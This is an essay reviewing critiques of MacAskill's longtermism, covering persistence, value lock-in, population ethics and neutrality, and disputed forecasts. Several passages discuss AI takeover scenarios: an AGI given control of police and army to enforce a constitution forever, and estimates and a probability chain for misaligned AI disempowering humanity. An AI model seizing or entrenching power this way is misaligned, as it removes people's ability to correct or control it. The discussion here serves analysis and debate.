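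Schwitzgebel's remaining version of the argument concerns probability. If an action has less than a one in a trillion chance of bringing one unit of benefit to each of a trillion future people, it would be better to give one unit to one living person for certain. He compares this with voting. A vote with a one in ten million chance of making a country $10 billion better off is worth $1,000, but he conjectures that the odds of improving the lives of trillions are many orders of magnitude below one in a million. The argument works only if they are at least six orders below, because one in a million is still a million times the break-even chance in his example.

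He is not sceptical about predicting the next few centuries. He told a commenter that the framers of the US Constitution rightly expected there to be countries in 200 years, and that Benjamin Franklin's plan to let an investment grow for two centuries and then spend it on the public turned out pretty well. He shares most longtermist priorities, such as preventing pandemics, but for the sake of the next few generations.

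Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, sees this as less of a problem. He says MacAskill's programme does not in practice require anyone to imagine distant millennia, because the best way to secure the long term is to pursue nearer goals. MacAskill grants that someone born in 1500 who wanted to improve today's world would have had little idea how. He therefore recommends taking actions that look good on almost any view, keeping options open and learning more.

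This is sensible advice, but it makes persistence less useful for choosing between projects. Baggini gives the example of plastic bags. A society that stopped relying on them might never go back, so he counts persistence in favour of the change. But the change would matter in a thousand years only if people would otherwise still be using plastic bags then, and nobody can say whether they would.

### Whether the present is plastic

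MacAskill can accept most of this about ordinary times if the present is exceptional. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity. Without one, we can't easily tell whether values are easier to change now than in 1800 or 1500. MacAskill also describes the modern world as having something close to a single global culture, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison of it to the Hundred Schools.

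Schliesser adds that historians also call that era the Warring States period. China was then divided into many states, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped its many schools of thought survive. If so, anyone who wants values to stay open to change should study the institutions that prevent empire and protect diversity. He finds almost nothing about them in MacAskill's argument, which treats technology as the cause of lock-in. Technology need not make values more alike, since writing preserved old ideas but also led to an explosion of new ones.

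Hyde accepts the pattern of change followed by stagnation, and thinks many historians would too, but he finds that the book doesn't explain what causes it. Theories of history offer several causes, including population pressure on resources, technology, and struggles between rival elites, in which values become rigid once one side wins. The forecast depends on which cause is right. If concentrated power makes values rigid, AI will do so only if it concentrates power, and someone who wants to prevent lock-in should watch who controls AI more closely than how capable it is.

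Jakob's diagrams plot the value of civilisation against time and show persistence as how long the line takes to return to where it would have been anyway. A stone sculpture in Oslo makes a longer bump in the line than a snow one. Strictly, this is the added duration, ΔT, because MacAskill's persistence also counts the years in which the same state would have existed without the action. Plasticity is then a reason to act now, before the line becomes harder to move. But technology has usually increased people's power to shape the world, and their understanding of the world has grown too, so it might be better to save resources for later. Jakob answers that irreversible changes may come first and that, as Scotscare shows, it is hard to pass on power to people who will use it as intended.

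Hyde thinks MacAskill forgets those later people. If a measure is certain to work but lasts only a hundred years, the next generation can enact it again. Hyde therefore thinks it is a mistake to prefer a 20 per cent chance of something that lasts a million years merely because its expected duration is 200,000 years. If, to invent a figure, each century's people had a 99.9 per cent chance of renewing the short measure, it would last 100,000 years on average, half the expected duration of the riskier one.

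The formula can accommodate this, because the years that later generations choose to add are not all credited to the first generation. But as Hyde says, someone who looked only at how long a single intervention lasts would undervalue repeatable measures. His objection also depends on plasticity continuing, because lock-in would take away people's freedom to repeat a measure. If MacAskill is right about lock-in, later generations could not make up for what the generation living just before it did or failed to do.

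### MacAskill's later argument

Plant suspects that MacAskill's appeal to AGI is special pleading, since people always think their own time is special, and he notes that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that this is a pivotal period. This suspicion has less force now that AI is advancing so fast, and Plant himself wrote that GPT-4 had made AGI seem a very present concern. But fast progress in AI doesn't settle whether AGI would make values permanent.

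MacAskill gives his fullest answer in his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He accepts that history has been in constant flux so far but says this could change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, because their successors wanted other things, and because inventions, rebellions and foreign powers upset their plans. He thinks advanced technology could remove each of these causes.

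MacAskill's main example is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, gives the AGI control of the police and the army, and stores copies in several places. Whenever a later version might have drifted, the power reloads the original to check. He compares this with summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

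Schliesser objected that a paper MacAskill relied on assumed an agreement among most of the world's great powers, which amounted to assuming world peace. The later essay describes scenarios that don't require most great powers to agree: one country might become dominant through a small lead in AI, two might sign a treaty that AGI enforces, or groups might settle star systems that are easier to defend than to attack.

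Lock-in need not be complete from the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving all of them. At 50 per cent, the chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. The doubling makes extreme persistence much more plausible than a constant yearly risk would, but the result depends heavily on a success rate that nobody has observed.

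This is a stronger case for persistence than the one in the book, but it is weaker on direction. MacAskill borrows a definition of lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about the long-run future, and he expects events this century to settle a good deal about that future's value. That can be true even if nobody now knows which choices would lead to a good outcome. He is most convincing about global dictatorship, where there is reason to expect a bad result as well as a lasting one. The people likely to seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator would never have to face an opposing argument.

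He also has a fair reply to those who, like Piper, think extinction is a more concrete target than values. If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve or aliens might settle this part of the universe, and an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are worse than human survival must already be comparing the quality of very distant civilisations. Schwitzgebel uses the same possibility, in his dolphin example, to argue that nobody can make that comparison.

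*On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in the journal *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but argues that concern for the distant future is unlikely to be among them while people still favour themselves and those close to them. It adds that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects will probably be harmful. If that is right, unforeseen consequences do not cancel out, and an action with large but unknown effects should count as a risk.

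MacAskill now thinks the American founders might turn out to have succeeded after all. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have wanted. They would deserve some credit, since they chose the values and meant them to last, but they could not have known in 1787 that AGI might make those values permanent. People who now expect AGI are better placed, provided they can find something useful to do about it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the next essay in the series, says that the whole case depends on the concrete actions available, and that the actions it lists are only potential ones at this stage.

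## Whether significance can be measured, and the disputed numbers

Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, so measuring it requires a unit of value. The same unit has to apply to freedom from slavery, a stable climate and the survival of humanity if their significance is to be compared. MacAskill and colleagues don't specify one. Their definition covers any source of value, and their examples include a headache, the QWERTY keyboard and the existence of civilisation. Some philosophers would object before the question of a unit arises because, as City Journal notes, they think ethics is more about actions, intentions and character than about states of affairs. They would therefore have little to count as significance.

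Hyde likens the framework to the felicific calculus of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and notes that it drops three of Bentham's criteria: propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether more pleasure follows) and purity (whether pain follows). A longtermist would drop propinquity on purpose. MacAskill and colleagues do count what a state of affairs promotes as part of its value, so they have not ignored the later consequences that fecundity and purity track, which would be a serious omission in a million-year view. A better complaint is that Bentham named his unit, whereas users of the SPC framework have to choose their own, and their choice can settle the largest comparisons in advance.

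### People who might never exist

The choice matters most for human extinction. The philosopher Kieran Setiya works through the numbers in his Boston Review essay *The New Moral Mathematics*. If humanity lasts another million years, a typical span for a mammal species, with a tenth of its current population, 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of premature extinction by one in a million therefore saves 8 million lives in expectation. A utilitarian who had to choose between cutting the risk by that much and saving a million people today should cut the risk and let the million die.

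MacAskill does not recommend acting on such tiny chances. Piper says she knows that he rejects that kind of argument, and Alexander thinks the book means something closer to a 1 per cent chance of affecting the far future. But Setiya's main objection applies whatever the size of the chance, because he denies that the 8 trillion people would make the world better simply by existing. He defends the intuition of neutrality, which holds that making people happy is good but creating additional happy people is neither good nor bad.

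If added lives count for nothing, the sum includes only the 8 billion people now alive. The second row of this table extends Setiya's example and is not his own figure.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by the cut in risk | Compared with saving a million now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might live | 8 trillion | 8 million | 8 times as good |
| People already alive | 8 billion | 8,000 | 125 times worse |

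MacAskill takes an argument against neutrality from the philosopher John Broome. In Alexander's example, a woman has a vitamin deficiency that would give her child a mild medical condition. If creating people is neutral, having this child is exactly as good as having none, and so is having a healthy child. The two births must then be equally good, yet almost everyone thinks she should correct the deficiency first.

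Setiya replies that "neutral" does not mean "equal". Having a child with a good enough life is on a par with staying childless, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He compares this with being a philosopher and being a poet. The two may be on a par, but a well-paid philosophy job is still better than a badly paid one, and both can be on a par with poetry. Likewise, having the healthy child can be better than having the other, while each is on a par with having no child. Hyde finds the same gap in the argument, which assumes that two outcomes must be equally good if neither is better.

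Setiya concludes that small risks of extinction do not outweigh everything else, though he allows that people may be doing much less than they should about pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in. This conclusion is compatible with thinking that extinction matters. In its account of a talk he gave, Long Now Boston presents an alternative view on which it matters that humanity continues, because people still have problems such as injustice and ignorance to address, but the number of lives does not matter in itself.

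### What parity does to the sum

Parity does not simply replace 8 trillion with zero. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) uses an argument from Broome to show that neutrality is "greedy". Each number below is one person's welfare.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never born |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neutrality puts D and E on a par, since E only adds a person. F is plausibly better than E, because it has more total welfare and more equality. So F cannot be worse than D, or E would be worse than D as well. Yet F differs from D only in adding a person and making the second person worse off, so the added life has offset the second person's loss.

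Neutrality can also stop a gain from making one outcome better than another. Setiya says that most people rank world peace first, the death of 99 per cent of humanity second and extinction last. Steele answers that neutrality plausibly makes even peace and extinction incommensurable, although peace would be a huge gain for everyone alive. If so, Setiya cannot rely on the second row of the first table either, because saving a million people and cutting the risk of extinction might be on a par.

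In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, Nebel (2015) calls values incommensurable when no single cardinal scale can measure them. Significance in the SPC framework is a ratio that needs such a scale. If a world with future people is incommensurable with one without them, the survival of humanity has no significance score, which is worse for the framework than a low score.

Nebel doubts that a difference in numbers alone makes populations incommensurable. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks parity can be defended against Broome. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, keeps neutrality only under restrictions, such as that no other outcome would be even better for the added people. When the restrictions hold, she treats the worlds with and without the extra child as *exactly* equally good, so adding the child would again count as zero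 in the sum.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell complains in *Puzzles for Everyone* that Setiya mentions none of neutrality's drawbacks. Neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for the living could make up for the loss of all future life. Chappell also calls neutrality or total utilitarianism a false choice. On a view he finds more promising, excellent lives count as gains and mediocre ones may not. The 8 trillion would then matter, to a degree that depended on how well they lived.

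Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Setiya and Wolfendale among the critics who suggest that longtermism holds only on implausible moral views. Neutrality alone does not defeat longtermism because, as Steele points out, large gains to people far in the future can still outweigh losses now when the number of people stays the same. Setiya's objection therefore damages calculations about extinction much more than the claim that abolition made later lives better.

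### Very large numbers and the wrong sign

Alexander has a blunter objection. He starts with World A, where 5 billion people have a happiness of 100. Adding 5 billion people at 80 seems harmless, and levelling everyone to 95 then seems fair and raises the average. After enough such steps, the philosopher has led him to a trillion people at 0.01, barely above the point where they would not care whether they lived. (A trillion is too few. Their total happiness would be 10 billion, against 500 billion in World A, so the argument needs more than 50 trillion people.)

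He would rather call it neutral or slightly bad to create people of below-average happiness, but he doesn't insist on this rule. If every set of axioms has terrible implications when extended to infinity, he will keep World A and refuse to extend any of them that far. He admits that this is anti-intellectual.

It is still reasonable to stop trusting our judgements about value at some scale, because people form them in cases with a few lives at stake and nobody has checked whether they hold for trillions. But Alexander gives no rule for where to stop. MacAskill says that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good, and someone who accepts this for the next thousand years needs a reason to reject it for the next million.

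People scoring significance might also mistake a good change for a bad one, or the reverse. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) asks what happens if people fight to lock in principles that turn out to be profoundly flawed, as those of slave traders were. A planter in 1700 would have given abolition a negative significance, and better estimates of persistence and contingency would have made him more confident that it was a disaster.

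Prospect largely accepts MacAskill's answer, which is to promote reasoning, reflection and empathy so that better views have a chance to win. That is a good policy for people who distrust their own values, but it does not let them put a number on the value of an open society in the far future. That value depends on what the society's members will discover, and people cannot score those discoveries before they are made.

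### The risk estimates

Expected value also requires probabilities, and MacAskill gave several in an endnote. He put the chance that AI systems with unintended goals would seize control this century at about 3 per cent. He thought the most likely course for the century was stagnation, a slowdown in economic growth. Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, disputed both estimates in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) and also cited the group's forecasts.

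| Forecasts made in 2022 | MacAskill | Lifland | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover this century | 3% | 35% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% | 80% | 81% |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected length of stagnation | over 1,000 years | 600 years | not given |

Lifland inferred MacAskill's 33 per cent from other figures MacAskill gave. Lifland's own 35 per cent is the product of six conditional probabilities: that powerful planning AI becomes feasible (80 per cent), that people have strong incentives to deploy it (85), that aligning it is much harder than making it look attractive (75), that the AI causes enormous damage (90), that it disempowers humanity (80) and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95). He took the steps from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who had used them to reach 5 per cent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had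 raised his estimate to above 10 per cent. Lifland said that on further reflection he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent.

The dispute over stagnation is partly a dispute over how likely transformative AI is. MacAskill's figures imply a 52 per cent chance of stagnation if transformative AI does not arrive, and Lifland's imply 25 per cent. If MacAskill had kept his 52 per cent but accepted an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI, his overall figure for stagnation would have been about 10 per cent instead of 35.

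MacAskill thought stagnation about 12 times as likely as an AI takeover, while Lifland thought a takeover 7 times as likely as stagnation. Their relative odds differ by a factor of about 80, although both are longtermists forecasting the same century. Piper, who says most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic than MacAskill's 3 per cent estimate for a takeover, explains why the disagreement matters. Improving human values now could be very important if people will be able to choose AI's goals. Otherwise, better values will not help, and the priority is to make sure humanity has a future at all.

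MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about significance. MacAskill calls it an open question how good or bad an AI-run civilisation would be. Lifland is at least 95 per cent confident that it would be bad if the AI were misaligned.

AI has advanced so fast since 2022 that a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100 now looks much too low, which also undermines the 35 per cent estimate for stagnation. Forecasters now debate timelines measured in years. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will go from handling nearly all knowledge work to clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nearly every field in less than four years, and a 75 per cent chance that it will do so in less than ten. In his 2025 essays, MacAskill also treats AGI as the event most likely to determine the long-run future. None of this shows whether 3 or 35 per cent was the better estimate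 of the chance of a takeover, because AI can arrive early and still do what people want.

### Crops, growth and figures without sources

MacAskill writes that even 15 degrees of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Setiya calls this claim shocking, in a passage that Belshaw reproduces in *Population ethics*. Setiya says the Earth was last six degrees above its pre-industrial temperature 251 million years ago, when more than 90 per cent of species died out. This is wrong, because the Earth was about ten degrees or more above that temperature some 50 million years ago, without an extinction on that scale. But that climate developed far more slowly, and there was no farming at the time.

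A discussion at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes MacAskill at greater length, showing that he offered the claim as part of a "best guess". The guess goes far beyond the evidence. MacAskill himself says, in a passage that heads Schliesser's (2022) *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, that nobody knows what the world would be like above seven degrees and that most research covers less than five. A lethal limit also shows only whether heat kills the plant, not whether there is enough water or a worthwhile harvest. Zaitchik, in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, adds that MacAskill leaves out drought and does not consider that mass starvation could lead to war.

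Zaitchik's larger complaint is that longtermism depends on endless growth, which he thinks physical limits rule out. He cites an open letter in which 15,000 scientists asked for a shift from GDP growth towards ecosystems and well-being. But MacAskill accepts that growth has limits and, as Piper reports, argues that speeding up growth might therefore make little difference to where civilisation ends up. Alexander notes that after ten thousand years of 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would be 10^86 times larger, but only about 10^67 atoms are within reach.

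Zaitchik is more convincing when he doubts that GDP measures what matters, since it can miss harms such as damage to ecosystems. Lifland doubts it too, but because it can miss benefits such as the value of free services. He thinks many of the most productive people would sooner give up half their salary than the internet, yet GDP barely counts that benefit. These omissions make GDP a poor unit for significance.

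Schliesser complains that the nature and sources of MacAskill's probabilities are often opaque, and that some of his data "seems to materialize out of thin air". His example is MacAskill's claim that countries' similar responses to Covid-19 caused millions of deaths. The book has about 800 endnotes but none for it, and the nearest one leads to an economist's blog post that does not make the claim.

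There may be no evidence to cite for claims about the far future, which is a harder problem to fix than a missing source. Wolfendale describes MacAskill's method as weighting by expectation, which requires a credence for every outcome. Forecasters can check their credences about next year's elections against the results and learn whether they are overconfident, but nobody will ever be able to do this for credences about the value of civilisation in a million years.

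### Whether rough estimates are enough

MacAskill and colleagues defend using even quite rough estimates, which they say may be informative because some events probably differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be a thousand times too high or too low. When two events are compared, one score could be a thousand times too high and the other a thousand times too low, so the ranking is certain to be right only if the scores differ by more than a factor of a million.

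The six errors will rarely all distort the comparison in the same direction. If each input's 95 per cent range is a factor of ten either way, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the comparison's 95 per cent range is a factor of about 280 either way. The comparison is more accurate still when the two projects share some of the same errors. For example, two projects that reduce the same risk of extinction have nearly the same significance and persistence, so a user can rank them by how much each reduces the risk, without knowing what humanity's survival is worth.

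But it is optimistic to assume that estimates are off by only a factor of ten. Plausible assumptions about abolition put its contingency anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range in one of the framework's three terms. The defence also covers only errors of size, so it does not help someone who is wrong about whether an outcome is good or bad, or whose outcomes cannot be compared on a common scale.

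In Setiya's example, cutting the risk of extinction saves eight times as many lives in expectation as saving a million people, a margin well within any of these ranges. If humanity also faced a constant 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 10,000 years instead of a million. The cut would then save about 80,000 lives in expectation, and saving the million would be better. If humanity instead lasts 500 million years at its present size, there will be about 50 quadrillion future people, and the ratio rises to 50,000 to 1 in favour of cutting the risk. That is more than 280 but less than a million. Nearly all of it comes from counting future people, and on Setiya's view adding them does not make the world better.
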